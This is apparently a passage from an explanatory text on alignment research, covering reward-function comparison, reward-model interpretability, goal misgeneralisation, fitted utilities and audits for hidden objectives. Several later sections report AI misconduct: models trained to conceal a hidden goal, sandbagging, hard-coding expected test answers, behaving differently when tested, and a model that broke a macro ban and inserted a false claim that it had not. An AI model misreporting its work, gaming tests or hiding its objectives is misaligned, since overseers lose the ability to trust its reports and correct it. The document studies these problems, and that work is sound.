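If a developer has two reward functions, subtracting one from the other would exaggerate harmless differences. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a distance that ignores them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compute it in two steps. The first removes any shaping:

C(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × M(*s′*) − M(*s*) − γ × M₀

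M(*s*) is the average reward for leaving state *s* with a random action and a random next state, and M₀ is the average of M over all states. Raising a state's potential increases the reward for entering it and lowers the average reward for leaving it by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel.

The courier example has three states: message unread, message read and parcel collected. Suppose all three are equally likely, γ is 0.9, and the calculation includes every move between them, even impossible ones. Under the original reward, only collecting the parcel after reading the message earns anything. M is then 10/3 for "message read" and 0 for the other two states, and M₀ is 10/9. For opening the message, C is 0 + 0.9 × 10/3 − 0 − 0.9 × 10/9 = 2. The shaped reward gives the same results:

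| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | C for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the message | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Collect the parcel | 10 | 0 | 5.67 |

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of C values over a chosen collection of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if one set of rewards is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 1 if the two are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best route as long as every move succeeds. The distance between them was 0.27, because the best routes differ once the agent can slip. Someone who only watched a policy in a grid where every move succeeds would miss the difference.

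They also proved that optimising one reward loses little of the other if the distance between them is small enough and the collection of moves covers what the resulting policies do. At γ = 0.99, the limit on this loss is at least 1,600 times the distance times the typical size of the reward, so the guarantee is useful only for tiny distances. EPIC predicted results better in practice than the guarantee suggests. In a maze, a reward learned from comparisons was 0.07 from the true reward and produced nearly the best policy, even after the researchers moved the wall. Two rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning were 0.57 and 0.78 away and produced poor policies.

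Gleave and colleagues then designed a reward to fool EPIC. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on the moves of a randomly acting agent, which rarely went there, yet the policy trained on it was among the worst. When they added an expert's moves to the random ones, the distance rose to 0.40. Any test based only on a reward function's outputs can't detect errors in situations that the tester left out.

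EPIC has other limits. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on moves unlike those in the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that the exact calculation needs every possible move, so it is feasible only in small environments. *STARC* (2023) developed a more general framework for such distances. The main obstacle is that, outside a benchmark, developers don't have the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggested comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the larger clusters, because different methods had arrived at similar results.

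### Scoring every possible word

It is possible to list every one-token answer that a language assistant might give, even though nobody can list all its possible answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten high-performing open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

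Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code last. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this happened because such words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the models learned from judgements about something else to penalise any mention of these groups.

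However, the scores reflect more than value. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, the ranking was not simply reversed. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. So a high score partly reflects how suitable a word is as a reply. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, this effect was still significant in eight of the ten models for "worst" but in only two for "best".

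### Values inherited from pre-training

To check whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was peculiar to one question, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of that question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a dictionary from psychology that lists words for agency (individual achievement), such as "success" and "ability", and for communion (relationships with others), such as "family" and "friendship".

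On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect approval. The difference, measured as Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data), was 0.40 to 0.43, which is usually considered medium. Llama-based models favored agency words only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while those of the Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

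A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, so those rankings probably reflect something other than approval.

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves. Even before post-training, Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively high probabilities as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. The researchers also calculated the Llama model's implicit reward relative to the Gemma model, weighting it so that words neither model was likely to produce would not distort it. By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked last, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom"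 scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both, to find out whether human judgements remove the difference. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, the two kinds became similar only after about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Another group's reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group's training method deliberately preserved much of the original language model and may have preserved its biases too.

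A likely reason for this persistence is that few comparisons bear on how much "love" matters compared with "freedom". Judgements about recipes and computer code leave that open, so the reward model keeps the language model's habits. These habits act like the prior in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, except that nobody chose them. Similar reward models may also agree because they share a starting point, which weakens the case for trusting a cluster of them. In the earlier token search, the choice of language model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how much the rankings differed.

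All this evidence comes from very short answers to unusual questions. Longer answers optimised for high scores showed similar patterns, but nobody has yet measured how much of the difference appears in a policy's ordinary conversations.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Token search shows what a reward model scores highly but not how it arrives at the score. The last step of that computation is unusually simple. The reward model multiplies each number in the final residual stream *h* by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

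*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Since each part of the network adds its own update to the stream, *h* is the sum of the starting values *e* and the updates *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Substituting this sum for *h* splits the reward into one contribution from each part:

*r* = *w* · *e* + *w* · *u*₁ + *w* · *u*₂ + … + *b*

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, bases all its tools on this equation. Suppose a tiny reward model compares keeping a clinic's notice with archiving it. Its stream has three numbers, *w* is (2, −1, 1) and *b* is 0. It has one attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by one MLP:

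| Part | Update for "keep" | Contribution | Update for "archive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Attention | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| MLP | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Total | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

Keeping the notice scores higher by 1. According to the contributions, attention favours keeping it by 2 and the MLP opposes this by 1.

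An engineer can check this by patching, which here means replacing attention's update for "keep" with its update for "archive". The MLP then receives the same input as it did for "archive" and so produces the same output, and the reward falls from 3 to 2. The true effect of attention is therefore 1, half its contribution, because the MLP had been offsetting the rest.

Nadaf made the same comparison in two real reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 64 parts. The last few MLPs made the largest contributions, especially in Skywork, but ranking the parts by contribution didn't give the same order as ranking them by the effect of patching. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For one pair of answers in Skywork, the final MLP contributed 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching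 the first MLP, whose contribution was unremarkable, changed the reward by 30.3.

Each average comes from only three pairs of answers, and the correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but none of the six correlations shows much agreement. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate when a late part is changed, whereas everything later depends on the early parts. This can't be the whole explanation for the final MLP, since only a rescaling step and the reward calculation come after it. The mismatch for that MLP may come from the rescaling, which the simple sum ignores, or from swapping activations between answers of different lengths. A large effect from an early part is also hard to interpret, because disrupting the first steps of reading a text would disturb almost any judgement about it.

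Anyone trying to identify the values a reward model encodes could therefore mistake a list of contributions for the reasons behind its scores. For example, a developer might see a large contribution from a part that seems to detect flattery, remove that part, and find that the scores barely change.

Readings of whole concepts can mislead in the same way. Nadaf found directions in Skywork's activations for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and compared them with *w*. The agreement direction matched *w* best, but in a test with only two pairs of answers, Skywork strongly penalised the sycophantic ones, so the match may not mean that the model rewards flattery. Adding the confidence direction raised the reward about as much as adding the hedging direction, although confidence and hedging are nearly opposites. The directions may therefore share something besides the concepts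 they are named after.

### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the answer instead of the activations. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe, in plain words, why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each description names a single behaviour, such as giving a concrete example. The method then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the description is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. Descriptions that pass both tests are used to train the explainer further.

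Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the fully trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. Even a description that passes may be wrong, because a rewrite can change more than the behaviour it is meant to change.

The explanations still helped repair the reward model. He and colleagues used them to find habits that seemed unrelated to quality, added those habits to answers people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the answers people preferred higher. This made the reward model harder to exploit in tests and largely preserved its general ability to judge answers.

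### Reward models built to be readable

Developers can build a reward model whose score is a sum of named parts, rather than explain a finished one. Some early attempts used decision trees, but Wehner and colleagues note that readable models like these can perform worse.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, which places a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model and discards the later layers. To compute the reward, SARM multiplies the strength of each feature by that feature's weight and adds up the results. GPT-4o names the features based on the texts that activate them. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight.

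On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, the largest version did slightly better than ordinary reward models of greater size:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM, same size, random features | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| SARM, middle version | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
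| SARM, smallest version | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

At the largest size, then, readability did not visibly reduce accuracy. The smaller versions are harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare them with ordinary reward models of similar size.

SARM's reward is a weighted sum of its features, so changing a feature's weight has exactly the effect that the sum predicts. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a feature associated with safety, the scores of safe answers to risky requests rose and other scores hardly changed. But someone still has to know what each feature detects. A feature that GPT-4o named "ethical considerations" also responds to a polite closing line that invites further questions, so its positive weight may partly reward politeness. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a related design. Four of its ten most prominent features for a test of truthfulness were directly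 about whether statements are correct.

In a concept bottleneck, developers name the concepts before training the model. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to score each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and readability. A second network weights each concept according to the request, so honesty could count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The reward is the weighted sum of the ten scores.

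The main experiment tested ways of choosing which concept labels to collect. Choosing the most informative labels improved the concept scores faster than choosing at random, but predicted preferences were about equally accurate either way. The paper doesn't measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses compared with an ordinary reward model. The labels came from a judge based on GPT-4o, so the "honesty" labels reflect how that judge interpreted the word. Training also adjusts the concept scores to predict preferences, so the honesty score could come to reflect other qualities people like. The bottleneck also leaves out anything its designers didn't include in the ten concepts, such as whether a particular message matters to a particular person.

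In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) take a less strict approach. They add four readable measurements to an ordinary text model: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the request. They scored how well the models separate preferred from rejected answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All ten language models they tested scored below 0.74 without the measurements, and the best score with them was 0.84. But the text model still supplies much of the reward, and each measurement interacts with it, so the weight on length alone doesn't show how the reward treats a longer answer.

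### Describing what the comparisons reward

Some of what a reward model has learned is already visible in its training data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly people's choices in a dataset favour various traits. A positive number means that people tended to choose the answer with more of the trait:

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena data | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
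| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

People favoured longer answers in all three datasets, but in the arena data they showed almost no preference for polite answers and little for less harmful ones. A developer who picks one of these datasets is therefore also choosing how much the reward model will reward politeness and caution.

Datasets also differ in subject matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mainly covers factual matters, while the Community Alignment dataset has relatively more about morality, relationships and how people see themselves. A reward model trained only on data like HH-RLHF would have less human evidence about moral questions, so the underlying language model would have more influence on its answers to them.

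Comparing the data with the finished reward model can help locate a fault. If the model gives long answers high scores and the raters also chose long answers, it has learned a pattern in their choices, and the developer has to find out whether the raters wanted length or the information that came with it. If the raters didn't favour length, the cause is more likely the language model or the training. For the clinic's notice, the engineer would find the cause in the data, which recorded only the messages that the person answered.

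## Finding out what a trained model pursues

Even a faultless reward model would not determine what a policy trained on it pursues. The mazes with red doors were a thought experiment about this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using games in which the reward was correct by definition.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

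In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

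An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The agent trained in the usual way got it only 3.6 percentage points more often, perhaps because it was better at staying alive. The number of coins an agent collects is therefore weak evidence of whether it is looking for them.

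Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A few clinic notices from unfamiliar addresses might likewise have corrected the email assistant. But a developer has to know which two goals the training data fails to distinguish before adding examples that separate them.

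In some of the other games, the substitute for the goal was less obvious. One agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and learned to pursue keys for their own sake. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

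The researchers were only guessing that the CoinRun agent had learned to "go right" until they tested it. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. If the actor had been following the critic, it would have stopped at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the same reward, so someone who examined only the critic would have predicted the agent's behavior incorrectly.

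Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from mere incompetence. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns a low reward in the new setting and, on average, its paths satisfy:

P(path | agent) > P(path | device)

The left side averages, over many possible reward functions, the probability that an agent pursuing each one would take the path. The right side averages the path's probability over policies with no goal, called devices. In a small grid, one policy reliably went to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave it a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the calculation gave it a probability of 7%. The method requires too much computation for complicated environments, and its result depends on which reward functions the researcher thinks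 plausible.

The distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters because making a model more competent can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a policy that plans using a biased internal estimate of reward. If the policy gets better at predicting the world, it makes fewer mistakes and pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

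### Editing a target inside a maze network

One of Langosco's other agents was a mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find the mouse's goals by looking inside its 3.5-million-parameter network. They first tested it on about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from that square. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, which suggests that it had at least two goals and that the maze affected which one it pursued.

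About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, which work like small maps of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that marked the cheese's position. To test them, they replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the square where the routes separate. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network to a high value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

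The control was only partial. It worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels did. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the edit could also have given the network the wrong position for the cheese without changing its goal. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's position to choose its moves, but weaker evidence about what makes it prefer the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, which is closer to what people usually mean by a goal.

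### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A language model has no maze to run through, but researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes. For each of 23 models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility function using this formula:

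P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to another, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The formula does the same job as Bradley–Terry, but allows a model to be less settled about some outcomes than others.

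Fitting the formula produces utilities even for random choices, so the researchers checked whether the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% in the largest models. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the activations, and for larger models their accuracy was close to that of the original fit. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, including values nobody had intended.

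The researchers also estimated exchange rates, meaning how many lives in one country a model values as much as one life in another. They fitted the utility of *N* lives saved in a country as *a* × ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Small errors in *b* can change the exchange rate substantially. In the example, reducing the gap in *b* from 2.3 to 1.6 would halve the rate to about five lives for one.

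### How stable the preferences are

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had already found significant limitations in a simpler measure of models' values, surveys of their cultural values. Choices between pairs seemed more robust because Mazeika and colleagues got similar results when they rephrased or translated the questions, but these changes left the task itself the same.

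Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified. The overall order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different contexts. Nuclear war, for instance, ranked very low in every context. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

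Exchange rates, which Trhlik and colleagues measured as the ratio of two utilities, changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs changed far more, but these extreme cases deserve less weight because small changes in utility can change the ratio greatly when the second utility is near zero. The value of a life relative to a large sum of money, which is less affected by this problem, still nearly doubled between contexts.

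A model writing a Reddit post may also choose what it predicts such a post would contain. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The same uncertainty affects the condition with no task. Earlier studies had treated that condition as neutral, but it turned out to be one of the most unusual contexts.

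A stable ranking might also have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. They then told each model that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome the model had been offered compared the results:

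| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't see a difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they were not simply ignoring the offer, because the harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been following a trained rule about harm, with no general tendency to work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

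Other studies found more stable preferences in narrower settings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar preferences and chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences about risk, and reports that further training could set a model's risk tolerance quite precisely. It seems reasonable to rely on a fitted utility function for choices like those used to fit it, but there is much weaker evidence that it can predict what an agent will work towards in a new setting.

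### Auditing games

Researchers can test the internal route by hiding a goal in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models were said to score recipes higher if they included chocolate and, more harmfully, to score responses lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

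The other five biases tested whether the model had learned a general goal or 47 separate habits. The model exploited these too, although it had only read about them. This is unusually good evidence that "do what reward models score highly" describes something the model learned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had acquired it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all of them found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find the goal. The game doesn't show how much reading the internals contributed, because the three successful teams could also search for the documents that had given the model its goal.

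Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to this model in 2026 to test natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into written descriptions. The auditor was now an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to show that the model had learned that its odd behaviour exploited documented biases of reward models. The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text, without the invented documents. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

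In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found one in which the added chocolate was identified as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text showed features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The choice of layer also mattered. When an autoencoder was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions often included the particular biases but never the connecting idea. That idea appeared only in descriptions from a layer just before the middle.

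The idea may not have come from the activations. The part of the tool that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model under investigation, so the idea may have come from what that part had already learned about the Oxford study. This would matter little to an auditor who only wanted a lead, but it would make the description less reliable as evidence of what that activation contained. The tool also added nothing when the auditor could search the pre-training data alone, because the auditor found the invented documents almost immediately.

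A success rate of 12% to 15% may still be useful. If investigations were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed 94% of the time. The auditors would still have to recognise a correct report among the twenty without a grader who already knew the answer.

### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools across 56 purpose-built models, because a single model can't show which tools work in general. Most of its results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, or a slight preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained them all not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times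 with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the investigator chose, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
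| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in an unusual position in which its training to conceal the behaviour works less well, and they don't read its internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models whose training had explicitly penalised confessions, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigator's performance because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

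Even with good evidence, the investigator could miss a hidden behaviour. One such behaviour was writing code that passes a programming test by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming tests, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. If so, the many reports in the previous example are less of a problem, because an auditor could test each with further prompts.

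Human auditors have also struggled to detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its ability by deliberately performing below it. In a 2025 game described by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models were unable to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural evidence is less useful if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description indicated this belief. This happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. It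 happened less than 1% of the time in ordinary use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data. In the destructive-coding tests, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

These percentages are better for comparing settings than for estimating what the model believes. Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions qualifies makes the result sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand were wrong, about 5% of transcripts would count by accident. The low figure for ordinary use suggests that such mistakes are rarer, at least for ordinary text. On SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark, but this may mean only that the model recognised a familiar format. The model could also recognise a benchmark without changing its behaviour because of it.

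The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method revealed fewer signs of suspicion than the model's written reasoning contained. The model had expressed its suspicion in a small part of a very long response, and most of the 50 tokens came from other parts. Even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't include the suspicion. In other runs of the same test, the model declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but a description included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This makes the refusal weaker evidence of how the model would behave if the engineer were real.

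It isn't always clear whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it would be in use. OpenAI has studied what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. A model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will be graded on following every instruction, including dangerous ones, and it could then look worse in the test than it would be in use. In some scenarios, this reasoning was so elaborate by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test or in training.

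During training, Claude Mythos Preview was given a task whose instructions prohibited macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The written descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned one. A developer who trusted the declaration would have rewarded the model for breaking the instructions.

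### Planted goals and natural ones

Auditing games use planted goals because the researchers need to know the right answer, but planting a goal may make it easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training 61 small models with seven methods. Each model learned one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

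The internals were still much easier to read in some versions than in others. Most methods added the quirk after the model's ordinary training. A more realistic method altered part of the preference data used in that training, which often made the quirk harder to find. The quirk was usually even harder to find in a second group of models, which learned it by imitating the answers of another model that had it. No reading tool or training method was consistently best, so a tool's score in an auditing game depends partly on how the researchers planted the goal.

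These models had about a billion parameters and simple quirks, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones, but its direction is still a concern. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a network, whereas goals that develop naturally may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

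The maze network is a partial exception. Its designers put the cheese near the corner, but they didn't directly train the network to prefer corners. Its mixture of goals developed from ordinary training on a correct reward. Even in that small network, researchers found only some of the parts that track the cheese. A goal that developed this way would be even easier to miss in a language model with thousands of times as many parameters.

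A trained model may also have no single goal, in which case even someone who understood its internals completely could not correctly name one. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had different targets, the maze network's target depended on where the cheese was, and language models rank some outcomes differently in an essay than in a video script. The model in Anthropic's game is the clearest example of a single goal, because one sentence about reward models explained dozens of its odd habits and predicted five that nobody had trained. But its developers had designed it to have one underlying motive.

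It is more useful to ask how far a proposed goal predicts behaviour, and in which situations. "Keep mail from known contacts" describes the email assistant's goal well if it predicts how the assistant handles new kinds of message and if causal interventions support it. The description might hold for personal mail but fail for invoices. An engineer could then say what the assistant pursues in each case without deciding which goal is the real one.

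## Using the model's own concept of human values

A language model learns a lot about people before developers train it to behave well, because predicting the next line of a letter or an argument requires predicting what people want and what upsets them. The model behind an email assistant therefore probably represents, in some form, why a missed clinic appointment matters, even if later training has taught it to archive the clinic's notice. If developers could find that representation and make the assistant act on it, they wouldn't have to build one from the user's choices.

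### From prediction to values

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He first imagined a program that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could point to them in a list of molecules. The same is true of trees in a simulated forest. Yet networks trained to predict often have a neuron, or a direction in their activations, that represents trees.

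Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about an object that is relevant far away from it. Noise in the air between a tree and an observer wipes out information about where each of the tree's molecules was. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it uses such summaries, so different networks should arrive at similar ones. Wentworth thought people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a network with a good concept of a person would also represent the person's values.

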